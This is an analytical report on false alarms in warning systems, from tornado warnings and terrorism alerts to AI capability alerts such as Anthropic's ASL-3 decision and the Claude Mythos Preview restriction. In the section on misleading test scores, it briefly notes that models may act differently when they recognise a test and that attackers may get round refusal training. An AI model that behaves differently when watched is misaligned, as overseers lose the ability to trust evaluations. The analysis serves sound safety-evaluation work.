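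In a second study, with 118 students, some also received an explanation of how the advice was calculated. The explanation didn't significantly change how often they followed the advice, but it reduced the damage from each past error by about 40%, compared with about 64% for stating the probability.

In the road-salting experiment described earlier, stating the probability also improved decisions more than any change of threshold. However, both experiments involved small sums and frequent events, so their results may not apply to tornadoes, which are rare and deadly.

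Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, asked residents of tornado-prone American states what they would do if they were at home at 7 p.m. and learned the probability of a tornado within ten miles. When the probability was 20%, the lowest in the postal survey, 60% of respondents said they would take some protective action, which could include looking for more information. An ordinary warning implies about 35% for an area of that size. Fewer than 5% gave inconsistent answers, such as acting at one probability but not at a higher one.

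Ugarov estimated from these answers that probabilistic warnings would be worth $76 million to $139 million more per year than current warnings, largely because fewer people would be killed or injured. People would spend more time sheltering in total, but that time would cost them less because those who lose the most by stopping work could wait for a higher probability.

These are stated intentions, and some are hard to believe. In a parallel internet survey, a sizeable share of people said they would take protective action even when the chance of a tornado was zero. Ugarov left that survey out of the calculation, but still assumed that everyone who looked for more information would shelter in time. Low probabilities may also be a problem. In Ugarov's simulation of current forecasting skill, only 2.5% of forecasts exceed 50%, so residents would mostly receive low ones. The survey can't show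 how people would respond to a 20% forecast after receiving many like it.

### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm system keeps the threshold of an ordinary alarm but adds one or more higher thresholds. Weak evidence produces a "warning" and strong evidence produces an "alarm". People can then ignore some of the warnings without ignoring the alerts most likely to be true.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this on 44 students in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. About 30% of containers were faulty. Every version of the system flagged the same 68 containers in 100, and the students learned how often each level was right. They couldn't check an alert before deciding whether to repair a container.

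| System | Alert | Number | Share true | Number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The grades helped students to choose which alerts to answer. If they picked at random within each level, the 38 answers to the ordinary alarm included about 22 needless repairs, compared with about 10 in the two-level system and 9 in the three-level one. But Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in how many faulty containers the students missed. In an earlier experiment by Bustamante and Bliss (2005), though, participants with graded alarms answered more of the true alarms and fewer of the false ones, especially when they were busy.

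A later experiment weakens the case for leaving the threshold alone. *Do we really need more stages?* added an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold to the comparison. That alarm missed more faulty containers than any other system, but the students who used it missed the fewest overall because they answered almost every alarm.

The break-even calculation used earlier for tornadoes explains this. The higher threshold flagged about 23 of the 30 faulty containers instead of 29, so the response rate had to rise by about a quarter to compensate. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students had answered only 56% of the low-threshold alarms, which left plenty of room for that increase. The higher threshold also cut the false alarm ratio from 57% to 31%. In the tornado example, the ratio fell only from 74% to 69% because the evidence was weaker and the events were rarer. A higher threshold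 can therefore be the better remedy where events are common and the evidence is good.

### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002 the United States introduced five levels of terrorism alert: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. It abandoned them in 2011, after official reviews found several reasons why they no longer meant much to the public.

Reese (2005), in *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a report for Congress, noted that the alert level had never been below yellow and had gone up to orange six times. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines in November 2010. The two lowest levels, green and blue, were useless if officials would never declare them, and people couldn't use a yellow that lasted for years to judge whether the danger had changed from one day to the next.

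Officials issued and lifted orange alerts but rarely explained what they feared. Of the six alerts that Reese counted, only two came with any detail about possible targets, and only one named places. The official definition of risk combined the probability of an attack with its severity. Orange could therefore mean a likely small attack or an unlikely catastrophe, and the two might call for different precautions.

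People also had little idea what to do, because the system set protective measures for federal agencies but offered the public nothing specific. Even the agencies changed little. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) reports that most said they already operated at high security, so an orange alert required few new measures. Schneier, in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, contrasts the colours with the American military's DEFCON levels, each of which requires units to follow particular procedures.

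The public couldn't learn from experience either. Reese reports that the department never explained the sources or quality of the intelligence behind its alerts. When no attack followed, the intelligence might have been wrong, or the extra security might have deterred the attackers. Nobody outside the government could calculate the alerts' false alarm ratio or tell whether orange was more reliable than yellow.

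A task force that reviewed the alerts in 2009 found "indifference" at best and a "disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that the system had worked reasonably well for police and other emergency services, who had settled with the department what it expected of them. On the same call, one council member said New York and Washington seemed to have been on permanent orange since 2001, and the chair replied that most of the country was still at yellow.

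These reviews relied mainly on the judgement of officials and experts, and did not measure how the public responded to successive alerts. They also can't separate the cry-wolf effect from confusion. But unlike the students in the laboratory chemical plant, the American public did not know how often each colour was right or how to respond to it.

The replacement system had the opposite problem, as it issued no alerts between its launch and May 2015 (Grossman, 2015). The task force had recommended keeping alerts narrow, telling people what to do and briefing them afterwards. Operators of other warning systems have tried all three.

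### Warning a smaller area

When the Weather Service switched from county-wide tornado warnings to storm-based ones in October 2007, people well away from a storm's path no longer had to take shelter or be woken by an alert. Forecasters did not need more evidence than before to issue a warning.

*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county warnings between 1996 and 2004. Storm-based warnings were expected to shrink the warned area by 70% to 75%, saving more than 160 million of those hours. Since many people don't respond to warnings, the saving in time spent sheltering would be smaller, perhaps 66 million hours a year, worth $750 million. This is a projection from the county-warning era, and the value is uncertain, though the study gives a 95% chance that it exceeds $100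 million a year.

Warning a smaller area could have led to more missed tornadoes, but Brooks and Correia saw little evidence that the switch changed the warnings' performance, according to a student paper by Chatwin et al. If so, forecasters removed most of the needless warning time while still detecting almost as many tornadoes, which they could not have done by changing the threshold.

The benefit for credibility is less clear, because even a correct warning looks false to nearly everyone who receives it. By Ugarov's figures, the average tornado strikes about 0.3 square miles and the average warning covers about 275, so when a tornado forms, a given house in the warned area has only about a 1 in 900 chance of being hit. Under county warnings, the chance would have been about 1 in 3,000 or lower. A family that judges warnings by what happens on its own street will see little difference,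 but it will be interrupted much less often. Smaller warning areas should therefore reduce warning fatigue more than the cry-wolf effect.

Smaller warning areas help only if the alert goes to those areas alone, and in 2011 Joplin's sirens still covered the whole county. The casualty studies also show no sign that the switch to smaller areas made warnings more credible, since Cho and Kurdzo found that the link between false alarms and casualties was no weaker afterward.

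### Explaining what happened

People who receive a false alarm need to be told whether they are safe. They may also want to know whether the cause was a reasonable forecast, a faulty sensor or somebody's mistake, since that affects how far they should trust the next alert.

In May 2020, ShakeAlert told residents of Ridgecrest, California, to take cover from an earthquake. A technical error had caused the alert, and no shaking came. A second message soon followed, stating that the alert was cancelled and required investigation. Jeanette Sutton, who studies disaster communication, and her colleagues interviewed 40 residents, then held focus groups elsewhere in Southern California with people who had not received the alert. Nolan (2023) describes the findings in *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm*.

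Many residents had sheltered for a long time, and after reading the second message some still didn't understand why the alert had gone out or what needed investigating. The message also said "well done" to anyone who had taken cover, which most participants disliked. They wanted a plain statement about whether they were safe.

A correction is hard to word because, as one participant pointed out, nobody can promise there won't be a real earthquake a minute later. Others suggested wording such as "no further action is required", which is true without promising anything about the next hour. Sutton recommends addressing safety first, then the organisation's reputation and public education. Speed also matters, as Hawaii's 38-minute wait for a correction showed.

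The study is useful for writing the message but is weak evidence that the message protects credibility. Sutton's team did not test whether people who received a better explanation were more likely to take cover the next time. Ridgecrest was also an unusual place to ask, because large earthquakes had struck it ten months earlier and residents were still on edge. The closest thing to a test is Bolton and Katok's second study, in which an explanation somewhat reduced the damage from errors. But those students learned in advance how the advice worked, and nobody explained individual errors to them afterwards.

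An honest explanation could also reduce trust. Residents may think no worse of forecasters after hearing that a storm weakened unexpectedly, but if they hear that one employee could alert a whole state by mistake, they have good reason to think worse of the agency, at least until it fixes the problem.

### Asking for less at first

An alert system can request small steps, such as checking the radar, putting on shoes or charging a phone, before it requests evacuation. If nothing happens, people have lost only a few minutes, far less than in a needless evacuation, and may still feel that the precaution was sensible. A request to check also implies only that something may be wrong, which can be true even if no disaster follows.

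Forecasters issue about 2.9 false tornado warnings for every correct one. A household that shelters for half an hour each time spends about 87 minutes sheltering needlessly for each warning that comes true. A household that first spends two minutes checking each warning, and correctly identifies the false alarms, wastes about 6 minutes.

Experiments support the first half of this argument, that people respond more when the first step takes little effort. In the chemical plant, students who could check their alarms rarely ignored them, even when nine in ten were false. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey also say that giving people information to help them check an alarm can remedy the cry-wolf effect.

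About a third of Ugarov's respondents said they would react to an ordinary tornado warning by looking for more information without sheltering. Doing so doesn't necessarily leave them exposed. In a survey Ugarov cites of residents in the path of an Oklahoma City tornado, 55% had received warnings from more than one source, and almost 90% eventually sheltered in an interior room or left. Another survey, after the 2011 Alabama tornadoes, found that many people watched the news and the sky and took shelter only when the tornado was a minute or two away. Waiting that long leaves very little room for error, and it doesn't work for someone in a mobile home who has to drive to safety.

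A first warning that only asks people to stay alert therefore suits threats that develop over hours or days, such as hurricanes, much better than earthquakes or missiles. It also needs a clear second step, in which officials tell people to act or to stand down. Without one, people will learn to ignore the warning, as they did the yellow terrorism alert.

The second half of the argument, that a false request to check damages credibility less than a false order to flee, is still an inference. It fits people's tolerance of earthquake alerts, which often call for only a few seconds under a table. But none of these studies sent some people false requests to check and others false orders to leave, and then compared how they responded to a real alert.

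### Which remedies have the best evidence?

Stating a probability ranks first because, in two separate experiments, people assigned to forecasts with probabilities made better decisions than those assigned to forecasts without them. Making the first action easy ranks second because, in the chemical plant experiments, it had a large effect on whether people responded, though not on whether they believed later alerts.

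Graded alarms rank third. In experiments they consistently reduce needless responses, but results are mixed on whether they reduce misses, and the terrorism alerts show how badly a graded system can work outside the laboratory. Smaller warning areas rank fourth as a remedy for lost credibility because nobody has shown that they restore it. They would rank first for saving time, since people outside the area have nothing to respond to. Explanations afterwards rank last because the evidence comes from interviews about what people wanted to hear, and nobody has measured what they did when the next alert came.

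## What would a false alarm be in an alert about AI capabilities?

An alert about an AI system's capabilities is, strictly speaking, a false alarm if the system lacks the ability the alert named. This is often hard to determine because developers can test for dangerous abilities only indirectly, and they sometimes act because they can't rule an ability out. Their precautions may also prevent the harm that would have proved them right. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Later evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in one of those skills but is unclear about another.

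### From a named danger to an alert

In September 2023 Anthropic published rules for what it would do if one of its models became dangerous. It was the first company to do so, and 11 others have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Under rules like these, the developer starts by naming a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, describes the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testing this directly would mean helping someone build a weapon, so the developer uses safer tests instead. It then decides what result would count as reaching the threshold and how it would respond, such as by strengthening safeguards or delaying release.

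*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three common kinds of test. The quickest compares a new model's scores on standard sets of questions with those of a model the developer already considers safe. Another checks for a skill that experts consider the main obstacle for an attacker, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. In the most realistic, novices attempt a harmless imitation of the whole task, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much more often the helped group succeeds.

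Anthropic no longer promises a fixed test score that would show a model has passed a threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, the company explains that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show this. Its staff have to weigh the evidence, much as a tornado forecaster does. This avoids basing a serious decision on a badly chosen number, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether an alert met the company's own standard.

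### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by researchers at GovAI, gave the first full account of how risk thresholds could work for advanced AI. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable, in terms of its likelihood and severity. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. American aviation already limits the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour.

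Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but they are much harder to apply to AI because developers have nothing comparable to aviation regulators' long records of how aircraft fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common kind, although they can miss how people will use a system after its release.

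Some rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies stricter requirements to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can measure training computation easily, but a large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous. Koessler and colleagues would use training computation only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

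Risk alerts are harder to score than capability alerts. A claim that a model can do something is either true or false, even if it is hard to test. A risk estimate is a probability, so one outcome is little evidence of whether it was right. Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would add 0.01% to the chance of terrorists acquiring a biological weapon. Ten years without such an attack would be almost no evidence against the estimate. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against hundreds of storms, but there have been far too few AI alerts for that.

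### Three ways for an alert to be false

An alert about AI capabilities can lead to three inferences, and each can be wrong. The developer who issues it infers from a test score that a model has an ability, and usually also that somebody could use that ability to do serious harm. People who hear the alert may also expect the harm to happen.

A model may score well without having the ability, perhaps because it has memorised the answers. Or the ability may be real but of little use to an attacker. For example, a model may be able to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but an attacker would still need the ingredients, a laboratory and practical skill. Even when an attacker could use the ability, nobody may try to, or defenders may stop those who do.

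The false alarm ratio depends heavily on which of these failures count. The table uses 100 invented alerts.

| An alert counts as correct if | Correct alerts | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| the model has the ability | 80 | 20% |
| somebody could use the ability to do serious harm | 40 | 60% |
| serious harm happens within a year | 4 | 96% |

The number of false earthquake alerts in Mexico City also depended on the definition. For AI, the first row is the fairest measure of the tests, and the second shows whether a strong response was worth preparing. The third is a poor measure of either, because the response is meant to stop the harm. But most of the public would see only the harm, so they may well judge alerts by it.

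A tornado warning covers a stated period, but capability alerts rarely do, which also makes it hard to call one false. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so it may become able to do things it could not do at launch. An alert that was false in April could therefore be true by September, even if the developer had not changed the model.

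### Why test scores mislead

Tests are often easier than the real task. Tests of hacking commonly use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a more realistic test in which a model attacks a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. But no one is defending the network, and the test doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off security alarms. A model could therefore take over this network and still fail against a well-defended company.

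Leaked answers also inflate scores. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, and if a test's questions and answers are in that text, a model can do well from memory. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking for leaked answers as a good testing practice.

When a test misses a capability, it is often because the testers did too little to draw it out. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. Attackers may also use more computing power than testers do. The AI Security Institute let models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt on its simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving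 when it reached the limit.

A tester can also mistake a refusal for inability. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but an attacker may find a way around that training. Some developers therefore keep less restricted versions for testing. Attackers might also combine two models that would each pass as safe alone, one good at ideas and the other at practical details.

Once the best models all score close to the maximum on a test, it can't show which of them is better, so a developer that waits for clear proof of a dangerous jump may miss it. A developer that acts unless it can show that a model is safe may instead act on a false alarm. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, when explaining its new policy, that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. It can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is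 high.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is among the limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

### Google's early warning

Google sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers critical. When a model reaches the threshold, the company has time to prepare safeguards before a more capable version arrives. This design is bound to produce some alerts about models that never reach the critical level.

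According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattack skills. A model at the critical level could help significantly with high-impact attacks, enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

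An alert of this kind resembles a tornado watch, which only tells people to be ready and isn't false just because no tornado hit a particular town. Google's alert is therefore better judged by whether a model reached the critical level in the months that followed than by whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was already dangerous. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed none of its attempts at one benchmark of full simulated attacks, according to figures collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That suggests the danger was not as close as Google feared, but the result isn't conclusive, because the critical level concerns help for human attackers and the benchmark tests models working alone.

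A false alarm about AI capabilities is less wasteful than a needless evacuation. An evacuation is no use once the storm has passed without a tornado, but AI models tend to be followed by more capable ones, so safeguards prepared too early will probably still be useful. Many capability alerts that seem false may turn out to have been premature.

Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decided where to set its threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond. This also means nobody outside the company can reliably count its false alarms.

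### Anthropic's safeguards for a danger it had not confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, without having decided that the model needed them. At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. The company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had met that condition. But Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

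Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

A developer that issues an alert unless tests show that a model is safe reverses the usual burden of proof. A tornado forecaster following this rule would warn of every storm except those that clearly could not produce a tornado. The number of alerts depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the danger. If tests get worse at showing that a model is safe, the developer will issue more alerts even if its models are no more dangerous than before.

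The wording also makes such an alert hard to prove wrong. "We can't rule it out" accurately described what Anthropic knew in May 2025, even if Opus 4 would not have helped anyone build a weapon. In that case, though, the safeguards would have been unnecessary, which is what people usually mean by a false alarm. Mackie's defence of single warnings covers one such alert, but if a developer issued 50 and none of the models turned out to be dangerous, the developer's standard for ruling out danger would be too strict.

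As a safeguard, Anthropic added programs that screen requests and answers for help with biological weapons. These programs sometimes block legitimate questions, and each such block is a small false alarm caused by the response to a possible larger one. The screening also takes a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

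Nine months later, Anthropic still found the evidence on biological risk ambiguous. It had supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but such trials take so long that developers release more powerful models before the results arrive. A weather forecaster, by contrast, learns within the hour whether a tornado formed, in time to learn from any mistake before the next storm. Anthropic's July 2026 policy keeps the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones in place, so the company has not treated the alert as a false alarm, but it has not clearly confirmed the alert either.

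Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other developers and governments to act. In 2026 it conceded that its doubts about whether models had passed the thresholds left it with a weak case for action.

### An alert based on a forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met another of its thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, because of what it expected from future models. One way to meet this threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If models normally improved as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would produce two normal years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

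Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amended filing for Anthropic's sale of shares, but no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

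A good reason to act on a forecast is that benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have made it. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. An alert delayed until there is confirmation may come too late, like an earthquake alert delayed until the shaking is certain to be strong.

A forecast needs details before anyone can score it. The filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. Anthropic also removed its forecasts for future models from the material outside reviewers could publish. If progress doesn't double, Anthropic could reply that the relevant models are still to come.

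Even past acceleration is hard to judge. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up suggested by its leading indicators at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2 by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The measurements are too rough for a difference of 0.03 to separate a correct alert from a false alarm, whereas people who score tornado warnings rarely disagree about what a tornado is, even if they sometimes fail to find one.

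### Was the Mythos alert correct?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. It backed the programme, Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of credits for using its models. Anthropic described the model as a leap in finding software weaknesses and in working out how to exploit them, both of which an attacker needs to do.

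Observers disagreed about whether the company had exaggerated. The podcast host Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50".

Part of the disagreement arose because no alert threshold had been fixed in advance. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's claim of a "leap" compares the model with earlier ones, whereas an alert is normally about how dangerous a model is. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the existing trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking skills had still crossed a frightening threshold.

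Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence two months after the restriction. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete another of its simulated networks, but later found that the stronger April version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who relied on the first results would have underestimated the April version, which is the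 one Anthropic restricted.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview reported five problems in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. One was a real but minor flaw, and the other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools.

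Four false reports out of five is a false alarm ratio of 80%, yet curl's maintainers also remarked on how few false reports there were. Even a careful tool will have a high ratio when a program has hardly any flaws left, just as good forecasters do when tornadoes are rare. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

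Where the alert belongs in the two-by-two table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences depends on what it is taken to mean.

| Meaning of the alert | Main evidence | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| A leap in exploiting flaws | About 7 months ahead of trend | Hit |
| A leap in finding flaws | Many more flaws found, but with much more spending | Hit or false alarm |
| Able to attack real organisations by itself | Took over a simulated network without defenders in 3 of 10 attempts | Hit for small, weakly defended networks; unknown for others |
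| General release would have caused serious harm | None, because Anthropic restricted the model | Unknown |

The second row may also hide some misses. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at it. If those models were good enough to be dangerous, the alert about Mythos was correct but late, and there should have been an alert about the earlier models.

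### Precautions that work hide the answer

Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado from forming, so forecasters can check their warnings however people respond. But restricting an AI model can prevent the harm an alert warned about. If no wave of cyberattacks follows, the restriction may have prevented it, or there may never have been much danger. The terrorism alerts described earlier had the same ambiguity.

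If a developer restricts a model and sees no harm, that is only weak evidence that the model was harmless. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would cause visible harm 80% of the time after a general release, but only 10% of the time under restrictions, and a harmless model would never cause any. If the developer releases the model and nothing happens, the chance that it was dangerous falls from 50% to 17%. If the developer restricts it and nothing happens, the chance falls only to 47%.

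Project Glasswing makes the question even harder to answer, because its members repaired the flaws they found. If Anthropic later released the same model to everyone, attackers would face better-defended software than they would have in April, so a lack of attacks would not show that the restriction had been unnecessary.

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that its launch, without the same restrictions, led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, so the two launches would not have carried the same risk.

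GPT-2, a model that generated text, is an older case and easier to judge because OpenAI eventually released it in full. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The alert looks false if judged by actual harm, since no obvious disaster followed, but it was at least partly right about the model's ability, since GPT-2 could write fairly convincing text. OpenAI had also presented the delay as an experiment under uncertainty, and misuse of machine-written text is hard to detect.

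Precautions obscure the harm a model would have caused much more than they obscure its abilities, because testers can still run harder tests on a restricted model. They did this with Mythos Preview when new benchmarks for exploiting flaws appeared after its announcement, and those results made the gap between it and GPT-5.5 clear.

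## Where should the threshold for an AI capability alert be set?

The right threshold depends on the response an alert triggers. A meeting of officials and outside experts takes so little effort that weak evidence can justify it, while forcing a developer to withdraw a model that customers already use requires much stronger evidence. Much of the argument about whether AI alerts should come early or late seems to be between people who have different responses in mind.

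### The case for a low threshold

Some of the harms that developers fear would be impossible to recover from. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each new level of capability. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 did.

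AI capabilities also rise quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluator METR, puts the doubling time of AI "time horizons" at about 3.6 months. A time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, draws on METR's separate study of Anthropic to argue that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully automate their own improvement less than a year away.

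Officials need time to meet, check the evidence and agree on what to do. If they need L months, and the measured capability doubles every 3.6 months, an alert leaves them enough time only if it goes out at

alert level = dangerous level / 2^(L / 3.6)

If officials can act in one month, the alert can wait until a model reaches 82% of the dangerous level. If they need six months, the alert must go out at about a third of that level, and if they need a year, at a tenth. San Francisco faced the same problem in the simulated earthquake. These thresholds assume that the trend continues and that somebody knows the dangerous level, which is rarely true for AI.

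### The case for a high threshold

An alert issued at a tenth of the dangerous level will look wrong for a long time, and may stay wrong if progress slows. Each such alert could reduce the issuer's credibility. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam argues that influential forecasts already exaggerate what models can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's measure give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google did. Naam's argument is about forecasts, but it supports a higher threshold for any alert based on benchmark scores.

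The tests may not be good enough. The funder Open Philanthropy warned that commitments like Anthropic's, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds, depend on accurate evaluations, and that capability evaluations were not on track to support them. A low threshold on a poor test will produce many alerts that nobody can defend afterwards.

Some people also suspect developers of exaggerating danger for profit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would favour the company. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. A costly false alarm may create opponents as well as sceptics, because a company that loses weeks of sales to a needless restriction has a reason to fight the next one.

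In the tornado and laboratory studies, false alarms weakened people's response, but usually by much less than officials feared, which partly answers the case for a higher threshold. Suspicion that alerts are advertising is also a poor reason to raise the threshold, because people who distrust Anthropic's motives will distrust its well-supported alerts too. Addressing that suspicion requires having a different organization issue the alerts.

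But the reply is weaker for AI alerts than for tornado warnings. If one household in 20 stops sheltering, the other 19 are still safe. An AI alert may go to only a few agency heads, and if the one with legal authority stops listening, there may be no response.

### Why a good test still gives mostly false alerts

Suppose that a panel reviews AI models every quarter, and that a dangerous capability is really present in 2% of the reviews. A test detects the capability in 90% of the cases where it is present, and wrongly reports it in 10% of the cases where it is absent. In 1,000 reviews:

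- 20 involve a dangerous capability, and the test detects 18 of them.
- 980 do not, and the test gives a false alarm in 98 of them.

Only 18 of the 116 alerts, or about 16%, are true. The test is much better than a tornado forecaster at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, but its false alarm ratio of 84% is worse than that of American tornado warnings because the base rate of dangerous cases is low.

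Now suppose that every alert leads to a second test, which detects 80% of dangerous cases and also has a false alarm rate of 10%. If its errors are independent of those of the first test, it confirms 14.4 of the 18 true alerts and only 9.8 of the 98 false ones. About 60% of the confirmed alerts are true. However, overall detection falls from 90% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8), so the panel misses 5.6 dangerous cases in 1,000 reviews instead of 2.

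About 3.9% of the models that set off the first test but pass the second are still dangerous (3.6 of 91.8). That is almost twice the original 2% risk, and about 17 times the risk among models that never set off the first test.

### When both tests make the same mistake

The improvement from 16% to 60% depends on the second test catching the first one's false alarms, but both tests may make the same mistake. For example, a harmless model could do suspiciously well on both if the answers had leaked into its training data. In the table, the second test's detection rate stays at 80%, while the share of the first test's false alarms that it repeats varies.

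| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | True alerts confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of confirmed alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 14.4 | 9.8 | 60% |
| 50% | 14.4 | 49 | 23% |
| 80% | 14.4 | 78.4 | 16% |
| 100% | 14.4 | 98 | 13% |

If the second test confirms 80% of false alerts, it adds nothing, because it confirms true alerts at the same rate. If it confirms 100% of them, it does harm, because it removes some true alerts and no false ones. Agreement between the two tests would look convincing in every row, so a panel should ask how the second test could have failed differently from the first. A shared fault of this kind contributed to ShakeAlert's false earthquake alert in Nevada.

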